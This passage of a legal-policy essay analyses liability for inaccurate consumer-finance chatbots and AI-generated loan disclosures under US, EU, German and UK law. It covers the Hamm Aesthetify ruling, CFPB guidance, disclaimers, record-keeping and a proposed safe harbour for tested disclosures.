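American regulators would probably pursue a case like Moffatt's under the federal bans on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, set out the elements. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead, on a material point, a consumer who interprets it reasonably. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term, or takes unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding or reasonable reliance.

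In a study of discrimination in lending, Gillis and colleagues used a simulated lender to turn the unfairness test into measurable criteria. They found that regulators had left key terms unclear, including when a harm is "reasonably avoidable". The same ambiguity affects chatbots. A lender could argue that a borrower could have avoided the harm by reading the form, and the borrower could reply that the chatbot was meant to spare them from reading it.

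The unfairness test also lets a lender weigh the chatbot's benefits against its errors. The deception test does not, so a lender could not excuse a misleading answer about the APR by showing that its chatbot had helped many other borrowers.

Consumers cannot sue under the federal bans. State laws fill much of that gap, and nearly all allow private suits, but the industry has lobbied for exemptions. Gillis and colleagues report that seven states exclude most lenders and creditors, and that two require consumers who lose to pay the company's legal fees.

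Lawyers mostly assume that these laws apply to chatbots. AGG's *AI Chatbot Compliance* advises businesses that a chatbot's statements count as the company's own under both federal and state law. Frost Brown Todd, another law firm, traces the principle to *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), in which a court held an insurer responsible for its computer's error.

### Do the Bureau's chatbot warnings still stand?

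In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (June 2023), the CFPB warned banks that they could break federal law if a chatbot gave inaccurate information or failed to recognise that a customer was invoking a legal right, such as disputing a payment. The omission experiments described earlier suggest that the second warning was justified.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) does not list the chatbot report, but that report described risks and was never binding. The Bureau did withdraw several documents that gave such warnings more force, including the 2023 statement on abusive practices, a circular on unenforceable contract terms and two circulars on the reasons lenders must give for refusing credit, one of which dealt with complex algorithms.

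The underlying statutes and regulations did not change, but the Bureau is less likely to act because, according to its notice, it is cutting enforcement back to what statutes require. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can continue to use the withdrawn interpretations in court. The chatbot warnings therefore remain sound advice about the law.

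### A German clinic's chatbot and British guidance

In Europe, the equivalent law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading statements and omissions that could change a consumer's decision. In May 2026, a German court applied the national version to a chatbot in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment.

Aesthetify, a chain offering cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. When asked whether the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. They were doctors but had no specialist qualification, and two of the specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. According to the company, its outside developer had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which contained no such claim.

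The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected each of the company's defences:

- **Autonomy.** The company said that it did not control individual answers. The court replied that it controlled the chatbot's instructions, as it proved by fixing the problem easily with a new instruction and a word filter.
- **The developer.** The company had to answer for its contractor's work.
- **Foreseeability.** The court did not think the company needed to have foreseen the error, but added that it should have, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications.
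- **Users' scepticism.** The court found no general rule that consumers distrust chatbots. It thought many trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

The company had switched the chatbot off at once and corrected it, but refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for repeating the claims. The court therefore banned the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* concludes that a business will often learn of such a breach only from the faulty answer, and should then act fast. The ruling was not final in June, and the company could still appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

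This ruling is stricter than *Moffatt* because the court did not ask whether anyone had relied on the answers or whether the company had been careful. A business that tested its chatbot well could still lose. But the remedy for a single error was milder, because the association wanted the claims to stop and recovered only 260 euros in costs.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, takes the same view in guidance rather than a court ruling. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and orders to compensate consumers. The guidance also warns against misleading customers through what an agent leaves out.

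### A correct form beside a wrong answer

If a lender's form is perfect but its chatbot has already said that withdrawing costs nothing, US law looks at the net impression, which is what a consumer would take from the communication as a whole. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed small cheques with fine print stating that anyone who cashed one was agreeing to pay for internet service. The appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was accurate.

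Under debt collection law, nothing else a collector communicates during the period for disputing a debt may "overshadow" or contradict the notice of the right to dispute it. A collector's chatbot could break this rule by pressing for same-day payment, even if the notice itself was word-perfect.

In the chatbot rulings, too, correct information elsewhere did not help the company. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the right page, and Aesthetify's website gave the directors' true qualifications. A lender would be in a better position than either company if it showed every borrower the form before they signed, with the duty to repay clearly visible. In a private claim, it could argue that nobody who had just read the form would still rely on the chat. That argument is weaker against a regulator, which only has to show that the messages were likely to mislead.

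### Can the consumer hold the business to the chat?

Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal never decided whether they would have overridden what the chatbot said. A participant in the scholars' exchange wondered whether a clause excluding earlier statements would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

Liability varies by country and product. In the United States, a signed written contract usually prevails over earlier conversations, particularly if a clause makes it the entire agreement. A borrower who heard "0.8% interest" and signed for 0.8% a month would have to argue deception rather than rely on the conversation. In the EU, the information a trader must give before an online sale becomes part of the contract, but this rule does not cover loans. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) warns that wrong statements about products or prices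 can create contractual obligations and claims for damages.

Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader's statement about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer took it into account. The trader can qualify the statement only on the same occasion. It is uncertain whether this rule covers loans. If it does, a form that appears in the same session as the chat would protect the lender better than one emailed a week earlier.

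Customers cannot hold a business to every answer its chatbot gives. In 2023, a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and call the offer legally binding. No court ruled on it, but ordinary contract law does not let a buyer enforce an offer that is obviously a mistake. The Hamm court left open whether a business is liable for answers that a user provokes with leading questions.

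### What a disclaimer can do

Frost Brown Todd suggests having customers accept terms under which a chatbot's statements are not enforceable unless a human representative agrees. Such terms may help against a contract claim but do much less against a deception claim. Consumers use a lender's chatbot to get answers, and it would be odd to leave a term that withdraws all those answers in small print, where it doesn't shape the net impression.

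A general warning that AI makes mistakes is weaker still. The borrower learns that something may be wrong, but not that withdrawing means repaying 6,000 euros within 30 days. Under the Hamm court's reasoning, such a warning is unlikely to be enough. A more useful message would link to the relevant clause when the chatbot discusses it, as Frost Brown Todd also recommends. However, Air Canada's experience shows that a company can still be liable for a wrong answer that includes a link.

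### Three deviations in the 36-month offer

The consequences depend heavily on whether the deviation is in the required document or only in the chat.

| Deviation | In the required document | Only in the chat, beside a correct form |
|---|---|---|
| "0.8% interest", without "a month" | US: about $1,859 in statutory damages if the APR is wrong. EU: possible loss of 929 euros in interest. UK: court permission needed to enforce. | Misleading. Regulators can act, and a borrower can claim if they relied on it and lost money. |
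| Late fee left out | US: actual losses only. EU: unclear whether it affects the borrower's grasp of the debt enough to forfeit interest. | Usually no liability, unless the chatbot claimed to list every cost. |
| Clearer APR explanation in non-standard words | US: lawful if accurate, but outside the model-form protection. UK: may breach the set form until the law changes. | No liability if it is true. |

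Even a borrower with a clear case about the missing "a month" may recover little. Someone who mistook 0.8% a month for a yearly rate expected to pay about 74 euros in interest and will pay 929. If contract law applied, they could recover the 855-euro difference. Damages for misrepresentation are instead meant to put them where they would have been without the false statement. If they would otherwise have borrowed elsewhere at 0.7% a month, they lost about 121 euros. If no lender offered less than 0.8%, they may have lost nothing. Moffatt recovered the whole difference between the fares, but a correct answer would have let them apply for the lower fare before flying.

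Liability has a different weakness when the omitted term is the late fee. Suppose 1% of 100,000 borrowers are never told about the 25-euro fee, and a fifth of those pay it once. Those 200 borrowers lose 5,000 euros in total. Hardly any of them will sue over 25 euros, so the lender saves nothing by fixing the problem unless a regulator is watching.

The third deviation could be a message such as "An APR of 10.0% doesn't mean 10% of 6,000 euros every year. Your debt shrinks as you repay, so the interest comes to 929 euros in all." This is better than the official wording for most readers, and safe as long as the lender keeps it out of the form. Pasting it among the US disclosures could be a breach, because those must be kept separate from other information.

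### Business, supplier or assistant?

In all these rulings the business that deployed the chatbot paid. The developer of Aesthetify's chatbot was not a party to the Hamm case. Consumers have no contract with the company that built the model and usually do not know which company that is. The business can try to recover its loss from the supplier, but this depends on their contract, and suppliers commonly limit their liability and do not promise accurate outputs. A small lender that cannot negotiate terms should therefore assume it will bear the cost of its chatbot's errors.

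This allocation makes sense for most errors. The lender chose the model, wrote its instructions, holds the contract data and decided whether to show fixed text. A supplier cannot know what a particular lender charges for late payment. The argument is weaker when an unannounced model update breaks a chatbot that had passed its tests, so a lender would be wise to insist on notice of updates.

Liability shifts away from the lender when the borrower's own assistant misreads a correct form. The lender has delivered what the law requires, and could argue that information given to a person's agent counts as given to the person. The borrower would have to seek any remedy from the assistant's maker.

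LG München I (2026), a ruling by a regional court in Munich, suggests who might be liable when AI-generated wording deviates from the required text. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had linked two publishing companies to fraud schemes that had nothing to do with them. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, so Google could not use the legal protections for companies that merely host or find other people's content. The court found it irrelevant that users could check the links. Google intends to challenge the ruling, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

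The analogy is limited because the people who sued were those the summary described, and the case was about their reputation. A borrower whose assistant summarised a loan badly would be complaining about a service they chose to use, probably under terms that warn of errors. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will not help either, because it provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for an expensive loan. For now, the borrower will probably bear most losses of this kind.

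### Who kept the transcript?

Moffatt won using a screenshot as evidence. Air Canada lost its contract defence because it did not submit a document that it must have had. It also offered no evidence of the bereavement fare, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped it. Records matter even more with a language model, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time.

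A useful record for the example loan would contain the full conversation, the version of the model and its instructions, the quote's identification number, the form, and the times when the form appeared and the borrower signed it. US lenders must keep evidence of compliance with Regulation Z for two years, and debt collectors that record calls must keep the recordings for three. The lender may be wise to keep its record longer, because the example loan lasts three years and a dispute about a late fee could start in the third.

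Records can also be used against the business. A searchable archive lets a regulator count how many borrowers saw "at no cost", and old test results can show that the lender knew about the problem. But a lender without records cannot prove that its procedures were reasonable, which it must do to use the Truth in Lending Act's defence for unintentional errors. Debt collectors face the same requirement under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act.

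### Do strict wording rules discourage better explanations?

Lenders say that liability rules discourage them from improving prescribed wording. The British government agrees, and in a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026) it says it expects reform to let firms tailor products and customer journeys. Lenders in the United States have a clear incentive to copy the model form, because doing so protects them from liability, whereas they would have to defend any improvement to it.

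The table above suggests the narrower conclusion that strict rules discourage changes to the required document but seldom forbid a separate explanation. A separate explanation is risky because of the law on misleading statements, which would remain even if every prescribed form disappeared. Business Quarter reports that the FCA kept its protections against misleading promotions when it relaxed the wording of credit advertisements in November. A cautious lender may therefore still say little, because any extra sentence could be wrong and the lender gains nothing directly when a borrower understands the APR.

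Abolishing fixed wording could even make such a lender more cautious, because the lender would lose a text it knows to be lawful. A better reform might keep the official form as an option and reduce the legal risk of explaining it.

### A safe harbour for tested disclosures

Protecting lenders whose generated disclosures pass a test could reduce that risk. US law already provides much of the authority to do this. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the CFPB approve trials of disclosures meant to improve on a model form, and treat the companies running them as complying with the rules for a limited time. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its policies on no-action letters and on its compliance sandbox, two other ways for companies to seek advance assurance. Its notice does not list the policy on trial disclosures.

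The best argument for a new safe harbour is that the present ones protect lenders who use a model form, even if their customers do not understand it, but not lenders who can show that their own text works better. Certainty about liability would also give lenders a reason to run and publish tests, which few do now. The law already takes careful procedures into account, through the defences for unintentional errors.

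The main objection is that a test covers a particular system in particular conversations, while a form is the same every time. The lender may change the model a month later, or its customers may ask things the testers did not think of. The companies with the most to gain would design and run the tests, and automated checkers would miss many omissions. If lenders were fully protected from liability, borrowers who received the rare bad disclosure would bear the losses so that everyone else could get a better one.

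This objection is much weaker if the safe harbour removes penalties but still requires compensation. Suppose 100 of 100,000 disclosures are wrong and each affected borrower loses $121. Repaying them would cost $12,100, whereas statutory damages could reach $185,856. A lender could afford to pay for the actual harm and would no longer risk the larger sum for an honest attempt to explain.

Such a scheme should cover only the explanations around the figures and required items. Software can insert the figures and items themselves from stored text and records, and the model-form protection already excludes numbers. The scheme should lapse when the lender changes the model or its instructions, and it should require an independent tester to sample real conversations. It should also protect only lenders that find and repay the borrowers they misled, because most of those borrowers will never know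 they have a claim.
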